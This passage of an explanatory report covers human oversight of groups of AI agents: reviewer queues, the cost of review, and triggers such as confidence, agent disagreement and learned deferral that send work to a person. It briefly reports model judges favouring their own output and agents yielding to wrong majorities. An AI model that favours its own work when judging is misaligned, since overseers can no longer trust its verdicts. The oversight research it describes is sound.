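Real agents don't take turns. Suppose eight agents each ask 1.5 questions an hour and the reviewer takes four minutes on average to answer one. That is 12 questions an hour for someone who could answer 15, so the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. The remaining 20% sounds like plenty of slack, but questions often arrive while the reviewer is answering another one. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from question to answer is

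W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of questions the reviewer can answer in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With eight agents, W is 1/(15 − 12) of an hour, or 20 minutes, and only four of those minutes are review. A ninth agent raises the average to 40 minutes. With ten agents, questions arrive as fast as the reviewer can answer them, and the queue grows without limit. The fan-out formula would allow 11 agents here, since each works for 40 minutes per four-minute answer.

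The queue model assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one reviewer answers them in order, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average time to get an answer with eight agents would be 12 minutes instead of 20.

The model also assumes that an agent with an unanswered question carries on with other work and keeps asking at the same rate. If agents stop and wait instead, they can't add to the queue, but they sit idle. The table compares the two cases. In the second, each agent works for an average of 40 minutes between getting an answer and asking its next question.

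| Agents | Time to an answer if agents keep working | Time to an answer if agents stop and wait | Agents at work at any moment if they stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 6.6 |
| 9 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.3 |
| 10 | Grows without limit | 11 minutes | 7.9 |
| 20 | Grows without limit | 40 minutes | 10.0 |

When agents stop and wait for one reviewer to answer, going from ten agents to twenty adds only about two working agents, because the reviewer can't answer fast enough to keep more than ten busy.

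Delays also add up within a group. If the planner, the database agent and the analyst each have a question that holds up the next agent, and each answer takes 20 minutes to arrive, the report is an hour late. The reviewer spends only 12 minutes of that hour on the questions. A waiting agent uses little computing power, so the delay mainly affects whoever needs the report.

Reviewers answer questions faster when they share all the agents than when they divide the agents between them. Under the original assumptions, two reviewers sharing 16 agents answer in about 11 minutes on average, compared with 20 if each looks after eight. But sharing means both reviewers have to keep up with all 16.

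### Switching between agents

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing conventional software was a matter of giving commands. Small losses of attention matter a lot to a busy reviewer. If the reviewer of eight agents needs an extra minute per question to remember what the agent was doing, each answer takes five minutes instead of four. The reviewer can then answer only 12 questions an hour, the same rate at which they arrive, and the queue grows without limit.

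Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. One developer became absorbed in one window and, on returning to another, couldn't remember what they had asked that agent to do. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but they were also what developers missed most consistently. One developer described a late response as "wasting my agent's time".

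The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works out which coding tasks can run side by side, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes for each of two projects with six small tasks, using ParallelPilot for one project and an ordinary coding assistant for the other.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
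|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt they were switching instead of making progress (1–7) | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Tasks completed per minute rose by 63%, and most ratings clearly improved. The small rise in participants' feeling of control could be due to chance, as could the changes in how well they thought their interventions worked and how much they trusted the output.

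Participants ran fewer agents than the five in the fan-out example, but the study doesn't show that three is the most a person can manage. In each project, two tasks changed the same file and another two had to be done in sequence, so only about four could sensibly run at once. Most participants were also fairly new to running agents in parallel. The agents worked on separate tasks, so these results apply to several single agents, not to a group that exchanges messages.

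More importantly, nobody had to review or merge the code. ParallelPilot cut the average time per task from about 3.7 minutes to 2.2. If each task had also needed five minutes of review in both conditions, the totals would have been 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain would have shrunk from 63% to about 20%. As agents speed up the rest of the work, review increasingly limits how quickly tasks can be finished.

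People who do less tracking may also be less ready to step in. Some participants said that piecing together each agent's progress helped them remember its work, and one who let the dashboard do this ended up "not thinking as hard". Long and colleagues suggest giving people a quick way back from the dashboard to the code and the decisions behind it.

### How much review a reliability target requires

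A company can also send only some of the work to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat the choice as a minimisation problem:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is a policy for deciding which cases a person reviews, C is the average cost of the agent and the reviewers together, R is the share of cases that end up correct, and Y is the target. The researchers choose the cheapest policy that meets the target on one set of cases, then test it on cases they held back to check that it didn't meet the target by luck.

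They applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. In 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, or 16 hours of a clinician's time at ten minutes per review, even though it would rank slightly higher on a leaderboard.

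Two systems with the same accuracy can differ like this because cases have to be selected for review before anyone knows which answers are wrong. Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 cases wrong. If the first agent has low confidence in 25 cases that include 18 of its errors, reviewing those 25 catches all but two errors. If the second is just as confident when wrong as when right, reviewing 25 cases catches about five.

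Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time, but didn't measure it. When they lowered this to 80%, 311 of 496 policies sent every case to a person. That makes sense, because a reviewer who succeeds 80% of the time can add only a little to an agent that is right 73% of the time. Even 90% could be optimistic, given how many errors reviewers miss in experiments. The amount of review a company needs therefore depends heavily on how often its own reviewers succeed, which it would have to measure.

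### Review in companies that use agents

People still do much of the checking. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that human evaluation was somewhat more common for agents in use than in a wider sample that included prototypes. Teams with agents in use were also more likely to combine automatic checks with human ones.

Even companies that build the most capable agents keep people involved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found that the company's AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly, although agents had automated parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much work people did, because a change that needed one sentence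 of guidance counts the same as one that a person mostly rewrote. In fan-out terms, it shows that agents usually need an intervention, but not how long they can work before needing one or how long the intervention takes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

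In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Half said that the number of proposed changes per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools. A 25% increase would take the reviewer of eight agents from 80% busy to 100%. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding a shortage of reviewers.

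At least some projects have these backlogs. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Vercel's AI SDK, a widely used open-source toolkit, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 proposed changes waiting by late June 2026. Vercel responded by using agents to sort the requests, reproduce bugs, and write and review fixes before a person decides whether to merge them. Other projects stopped accepting changes from outsiders. In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. This shortens the queue for human reviewers but has the same weakness as self-reflection.

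### When doing the task by hand costs less

Review can take so long that the agents save nothing. Suppose a person could do the task in H minutes, checking the agents' result takes V minutes, and the agents succeed with probability s. If they fail, the person does the task from scratch. The average time with agents is V + (1 − s)H, so they save time only if

V < s × H

If the finance reviewer could write the headphones report in 60 minutes and the group gets it right 80% of the time, using the group saves time only if checking takes less than 48 minutes. Comparing the totals with the company's accounts might take ten minutes. But if the reviewer has to recalculate every product line to trust the figures, checking could take 55 minutes, and writing the report by hand would be quicker.

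The limit on checking time falls as agents fail more often. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. For a three-hour task, checking would have to take less than 83 minutes. This calculation treats every failed attempt as worthless, so the limit is too strict if a short comment from a person would fix some of them.

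The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. Suppose the reviewer checks the report in ten minutes but misses 40% of the wrong ones, and each missed error later takes ten hours to put right. The average time per report is then

10 + (0.12 × 60) + (0.08 × 600) ≈ 65 minutes

The reviewer correctly rejects and rewrites 12% of the reports, and another 8% go out with errors. By this measure the group is slower than a person working alone, even though each check takes only ten minutes. A fair comparison would also count the errors people make when they write the reports themselves.

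Running the agents also costs money. Udinmwen reports that the coding agents of OpenAI's top researchers cost up to $23,000 a day, enough to pay a reviewer for 460 hours at $50 an hour. Coordination also takes time. One developer interviewed for ParallelPilot found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of the same code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

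Most companies may not know whether their agents are still worth using once the work of review is counted. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, only 38.7% of teams with agents in use had explicitly compared them with an alternative. The finance department could check by having someone write a few of the quarterly reports by hand and comparing the time and errors with those of the group and its reviewer.

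## When a group of agents should ask a person

Checking agents' work can take a person longer than doing the task by hand, so a group of agents can't ask about everything. It needs a trigger, or a rule for when to stop and ask a person. The trigger can be a fixed checkpoint, low confidence, disagreement between agents, or a policy learned in training. All except the fixed checkpoint depend on some sign in the agents' work that the answer may be wrong.

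### Fixed checkpoints and low confidence

A fixed checkpoint sends work to a person at a stage the company chose in advance, such as just before a profit report goes to the board. It would have sent the headphones report to a reviewer even though no agent had noticed the missing refunds. But it sends every other report too, so if 10 of 100 reports are wrong and each check takes ten minutes, reviewers spend 900 of their 1,000 minutes on correct reports. People also become less alert when errors are rare.

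A confidence trigger is meant to save reviewers' time by sending them only doubtful answers. The agent can state how sure it is, or the developer can run it several times and count how often the answers match. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) suggests using the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of doubt, because models reasoned for longer about content moderation decisions that people also found hard. The study covered only one moderation task.

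Researchers often measure such triggers by AUROC. This is the probability that the trigger marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A confidence trigger works only as well as the agent can judge when it is likely to be wrong. Hu makes this point in *One Axis, No Brake* about agents that change their answers under pressure from others. A change does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking the harmful changes requires knowing whether it was right. An agent deciding whether to defer to a person needs to know the same thing about its own answer. The database agent, for example, had no reason to doubt the query that left out the refunds.

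### Disagreement before and after discussion

Disagreement between agents is a sign of doubt that a single agent can't provide. If three database agents work separately and only one subtracts refunds, their totals will differ, which is a sign that something needs checking. But if the agents discuss the question before anyone looks at their answers, much of this information is lost.

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested three agents with different specialist roles on medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. The agents answered separately, read a summary of all three analyses, and answered again. Agreement among the first answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.69. For the second answers, the AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

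An example shows how this happens. If a trigger records only whether the agents were unanimous, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (u(right) − u(wrong)) / 2

where u(right) is the share of right answers that were unanimous and u(wrong) is the share of wrong ones. Suppose these are 70% and 40% before discussion, which gives 0.65. If two thirds of the split votes then become unanimous, whether the majority is right or wrong, the shares rise to 90% and 80% and the AUROC falls to 0.55. If dissenters gave way only to correct majorities, the shares would be 90% and 40% and the AUROC would rise to 0.75. So convergence isn't harmful in itself. The problem is that dissenters give way to wrong majorities too. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, an agent that alone had the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases.

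The remedy only requires saving the first votes. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, kept the 80% of English questions with the most agreement and deferred the rest. When agreement was measured on the first votes, 10.2% of the kept answers were wrong, compared with 15.5% when it was measured on the later votes. Using three different models didn't prevent the loss of information, and neither did showing the agents each other's full analyses.

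The discussion also did little to improve accuracy. On the English questions, taking the most common of five separate answers from one model was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than the discussion. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical reason: if the agents are alike and update their beliefs in the same way, debate doesn't change the expected share of correct answers.

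No clinician answered the deferred questions in Nguyen and colleagues' study, so the study shows which questions to send to a person but not how much the person would help.

### Letting a non-expert choose between two answers

*Position: Human Don't need to Know the Answer to Help* (2025), a position paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that when agents disagree, asking a person can improve the result even if that person lacks the relevant expertise. A language model summarises the dispute as a choice between two options, the person picks one, and the debate continues with that guidance. According to the paper, agents on the wrong track can overwhelm those on the right one, and even an intuitive judgement from outside the group can prevent this.

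Suppose one agent reports a profit on headphones and another reports a loss because of returns. A warehouse worker who has seen the returned boxes could pick the correct report without knowing accounting or being able to read the query. But that worker has relevant knowledge, and the paper makes the stronger claim that intuition helps even without it.

Whether asking a non-expert helps depends on how well the agents would have settled the dispute themselves. In Nguyen and colleagues' English questions, when the first vote was two to one and the agents later became unanimous, the final answer was right 58% to 63% of the time. A non-expert would have to be right more often than that on similar questions. Guessing between two options would be right at most 50% of the time, since both could be wrong. A non-expert might do better on a travel plan than on a medical exam.

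Experiments on AI debate support showing a reviewer two opposing answers. In a debate, models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that people judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that debate made people more accurate, while consultancy made them more confident but not more accurate. A group of agents that shows its reviewer only its consensus, without the arguments against it, is doing something close to consultancy.

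The summary can also mislead. In the 2024 experiment, the most common reason people chose the wrong answer was that the model defending the right answer argued weakly. A model that compresses a long dispute into two sentences could also weaken the argument for the right answer.

### Disagreement about values

Some disputes between agents have no correct answer. If the sales manager wants a report to measure demand and the finance department wants it to measure profit, two agents may both know about the refunds and still disagree about whether to subtract them. More computation won't resolve this, because a person has to decide what the report is for.

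Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to identify content moderation cases that agents should refer to a person. They ran five agents on the same model and told them to focus, respectively, on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote a justification. The software converted the justifications into vectors and averaged the similarity of all ten pairs. It counted the verdicts as an agreement if at least four agents gave the same one, and the reasoning as "convergent" if the average similarity was at least 0.72.

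The researchers then compared the resulting four groups with the disagreement among people who had rated the same 1,000 posts for hate speech.

| Group | Justifications | Verdicts | Posts | Average disagreement among people (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | Different | At least four of five agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent agreement | Similar | At least four of five agree | 41 | 0.59 |
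| Divergent disagreement | Different | Three to two | 635 | 0.73 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Three to two | 127 | 0.81 |

Sending every split vote to a person would mean reviewing 762 of the 1,000 posts. Wawer and Chudziak propose prioritizing convergent disagreement, where the agents notice the same things but weigh them differently. They had presented the idea and preliminary results in an ICLR workshop paper, *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, which reported large differences in human disagreement depending on whether the agents agreed on a verdict.

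The newer study also compared triggers, by how well they found the quarter of posts that divided people most.

| Trigger | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Consistency of one agent's repeated answers | 0.64 |
| How evenly the five votes split | 0.66 |
| Difference between the justifications | 0.68 |
| The four groups above | 0.72 |

The improvement is modest. People disagreed nearly as much about the 635 posts in the divergent group as about the 127 in the convergent one. Posts with convergent agreement, which the theory treats as safe to automate, divided people more than posts with divergent agreement, although there were only 41 of them. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) also uses more than the vote count, with features such as how much the agents' evidence overlaps and how strong their arguments are.

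These results predict where people will disagree, not where the agents are wrong. Sending a divisive post to one moderator gets a decision from someone accountable, but another moderator might have decided differently. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that people may disagree because a post is unclear or lacks context, and that agents may invent their justifications after reaching a verdict.

### Errors that all the agents share

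A disagreement trigger can't catch an error that every agent makes. If all three database agents leave out the refunds, the vote is unanimous. On Nguyen and colleagues' English questions, answers that were unanimous before and after discussion were wrong 6% to 19% of the time, depending on the model. Wawer and Chudziak cite Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* for the related finding that agents with shared training data converge on shared misconceptions when they debate.

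Giving agents different instructions can help. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents identical prompts, their method lost its advantage over measuring how much the justifications differed. An agent told to think like an auditor might ask about returns when the others don't. But agents with different roles can still miss the same things if they run on the same model, and the person who writes the roles has to think of the right ones.

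A company can also check some unanimous answers at random. Suppose 10% of unanimous reports are wrong and the reviewer notices 60% of the errors. Each randomly chosen report then has a 6% chance of revealing an error, and the chance that 50 of them reveal at least one is

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The random sample will miss most of the errors, but it shows that unanimous answers can't be trusted. Finding one error, such as the missing refunds, may lead to a correction that fixes many reports.

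### HILA: learning when to ask

A developer can also train the agents to decide when to ask. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces HILA, a system that does this. In the main experiments, three agents work on a question for three rounds. Each agent sees the question, its own latest answer and the others' answers, sometimes with simple cues about whether the group is converging. It then chooses one of three actions.

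| Action | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse | Adopts another agent's answer | Correctness |
| Create | Writes a new answer | Correctness − C(create) |
| Defer | Asks the expert and adopts the expert's answer | Correctness − C(defer) |

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. C(create) and C(defer) are small penalties, and C(defer) is the larger of the two. The other agents see the expert's answer in the next round and can endorse it, so one request can help the whole group or spread the expert's mistake.

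Suppose the expert is right 85% of the time and deferring costs 0.1. The average reward for deferring is 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. Endorsing an answer that is right 70% of the time earns 0.70, so the agent should defer. If that answer is right 80% of the time, endorsing earns 0.80 and the agent should not ask, even though the expert is more accurate. In general, deferring beats endorsing when

p < q − C(defer)

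where p is the chance that the endorsed answer is right and q is the chance that the expert is. With a cost of 0.5, the highest that the researchers tried, the agent would defer only if the answer had less than a 35% chance of being right. In their tests, a higher cost did make agents defer less, but it could also lower accuracy. A company could raise the cost when its reviewers are overloaded.

The agents don't have the values of p and q, so they have to learn from examples when asking is worthwhile. The training software tries each action from the same starting point and compares its reward with the average. Suppose the only answer to endorse is wrong, while a new answer and the expert's answer are both right. If the penalty is 0.05 for creating and 0.1 for deferring, the rewards for endorsing, creating and deferring are 0, 0.95 and 0.90, and the average is about 0.62. Training makes endorsing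 less likely in similar situations and creating and deferring more likely, with a slightly stronger push towards creating.

This changes when agents ask, but adds no new knowledge. A second kind of training therefore uses the expert's worked answers. For each deferred question, it adjusts the model to reduce

L = −Σ log P(token i of the expert's answer, given the question, the discussion and the earlier tokens)

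The model learns to produce the expert's reasoning and answer on its own. The training used about 8,000 sets of compared actions and 2,000 expert answers.

Yang, Cao and colleagues tested HILA on GSM8K (school maths), AMC (competition maths) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects). The table gives results for agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Training | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: deferral | AMC: accuracy | AMC: deferral | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: deferral |
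|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 29% | 33.3% | 24% | 68.3% | 19% |
| When to ask | 88.4% | 26% | 32.5% | 20% | 70.5% | 15% |
| When to ask, plus the expert's answers | 89.9% | 17% | 35.8% | 12% | 73.6% | 5% |

The fully trained agents asked a person less often and answered more accurately, mostly because of the second kind of training. The model also improved in setups without deferral. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 82.1% when it worked alone and from 83.5% to 88.9% in an ordinary debate among agents.

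The deferral rates are shares of the agents' decisions, not of the questions. If three agents each made three decisions about a question, a rate of 17% would mean about 1.5 requests per question. A system with real reviewers would have to combine those requests, or people would answer the same question more than once.

### Learning to ask or learning from a stronger model

In these experiments, the "human expert" was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model stronger than the agents. For agents running on the more capable Qwen models, it was GPT-4o. This suggests that much of the improvement came simply from small models consulting a stronger one and training on its answers. Developers have long trained models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, without any policy for when to ask.

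HILA's results fit this explanation. The group scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training added only 1.7 points. The groups it was compared with had no access to GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a good deferral policy. The improvement in setups without deferral also fits, especially since the GSM8K training questions came from the same collection as the test questions.

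The expert's strength mattered. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the expert, untrained HILA scored only 17.5% on AMC, less than the 19.3% that the same small model achieved by debating with copies of itself. To test whether choosing when to ask contributes to the learning, researchers could train one model on the expert's answers to deferred questions and another on the same number of answers to randomly chosen questions. If the first did no better, choosing when to ask would have contributed little.

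Yang, Cao and colleagues also ran a smaller study with real people. Twenty PhD students answered the questions in advance, giving both a short idea and a full solution, which the software then passed to the agents. For GSM8K and MMLU, the researchers chose a mix of questions on which the agents had agreed, disagreed, or agreed on a wrong answer, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Source of help | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
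|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, when agents ask | 77.3% | 33.3% | 67.3% |
| Students, when agents ask | 78.7% | 61.7% | 75.3% |
| Students' short ideas at the start, then GPT-4o when agents ask | 78.3% | 34.2% | 79.3% |
| Students' full solutions at the start, then GPT-4o when agents ask | 90.7% | 65.8% | 86.7% |
| Students without agents | 95.0% | 97.5% | 88.0% |

Human answers helped more than GPT-4o's on all three tests, and by far the most on competition maths. But the students working alone beat every version of the group. On AMC, the students were right 97.5% of the time, while the group scored 65.8% even when it started with their full solutions, including the final answers. Agents can therefore fail even when a person gives them the right answer. And if a person has already written a full solution, using the group saves no work.

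The study is good evidence that real expertise can help HILA's agents, but much weaker evidence about how the human feedback loop would work in a company. The students didn't see the agents' drafts, wait in a queue or have to switch between tasks, and the results don't show what agents would learn from training on the students' answers.

### Simulated humans and real users

Simulating a person with a model makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but the simulated person usually answers at once and doesn't get tired. It may also make the same mistakes as the agents, since both are language models. In competition maths, simulation with GPT-4o greatly understated how much the PhD students could help. With less expert people, simulation could overstate the help.

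In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) tested single agents, rather than groups, working with simulated and real users. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The person and the agent shared a workspace, and either could act or send a message without waiting for a turn. In the simulation, GPT-4o played the user and received hidden information about the task, such as preferences that the original request left out.

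Working with the simulated user often made agents less likely to finish within the step limit. An agent running on GPT-4o delivered 87.3% of its travel plans alone and 74.5% with the simulated user. The plans it delivered with the user were better, averaging 0.64 out of 1 instead of 0.59. But if missing plans count as zero, the average falls from 0.52 alone to 0.48 with the user. By the same calculation, the average for data analysis falls from 0.40 to 0.29, while the average for the writing task hardly changes. A rule for when to ask a person can therefore improve the finished answers and still make the system worse if the conversation uses up the steps needed for the task.

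Results with real users were more favourable. They preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of agents working alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections, though they may have favoured work they had helped to produce. Communication failures occurred in 65% of these sessions, and the agent failed to keep track of the situation in 40%. The simulated and real tests used different tasks and measures, so the gap between their results doesn't show how accurate the simulation was. Shao and colleagues say that simulated humans can't fully replace real ones in evaluation.

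A deferral policy still needs data on how often people answer, how long they take, and how often they are right about the questions the agents find hard. A company could collect this data in a short trial and use it to set q and C(defer), instead of assuming that its reviewers behave like GPT-4o.

### Replacing the person with a model

A company may wonder whether it needs a human reviewer if a model can play that role in an experiment. Models are fast and can recognise some known dangers better than people, as the automatic checker for Claude Code did. The evidence on harder judgements is mixed.

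In the 2024 debate experiment, people judged more accurately than models under every procedure. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) found that on controversial factual claims, models playing the part of particular kinds of people judged more accurately than humans, who were right 70.1% of the time. In the 2026 experiment, debate made some weaker model judges more accurate and others less accurate. When several copies of one model judged together, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones.

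Models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output. If the finance department corrected the headphones report by hand and asked the model that wrote the original to choose between the two versions, the model might choose its own uncorrected version. A different reviewer model could reduce this bias, but wouldn't catch errors that both models share.

Before replacing its reviewers, the finance department could give the model and a person the same past reports, some by agents and some by accountants, without saying who wrote them. The closed accounts would show which reports were right. The model should see exactly the records it would have in normal use.
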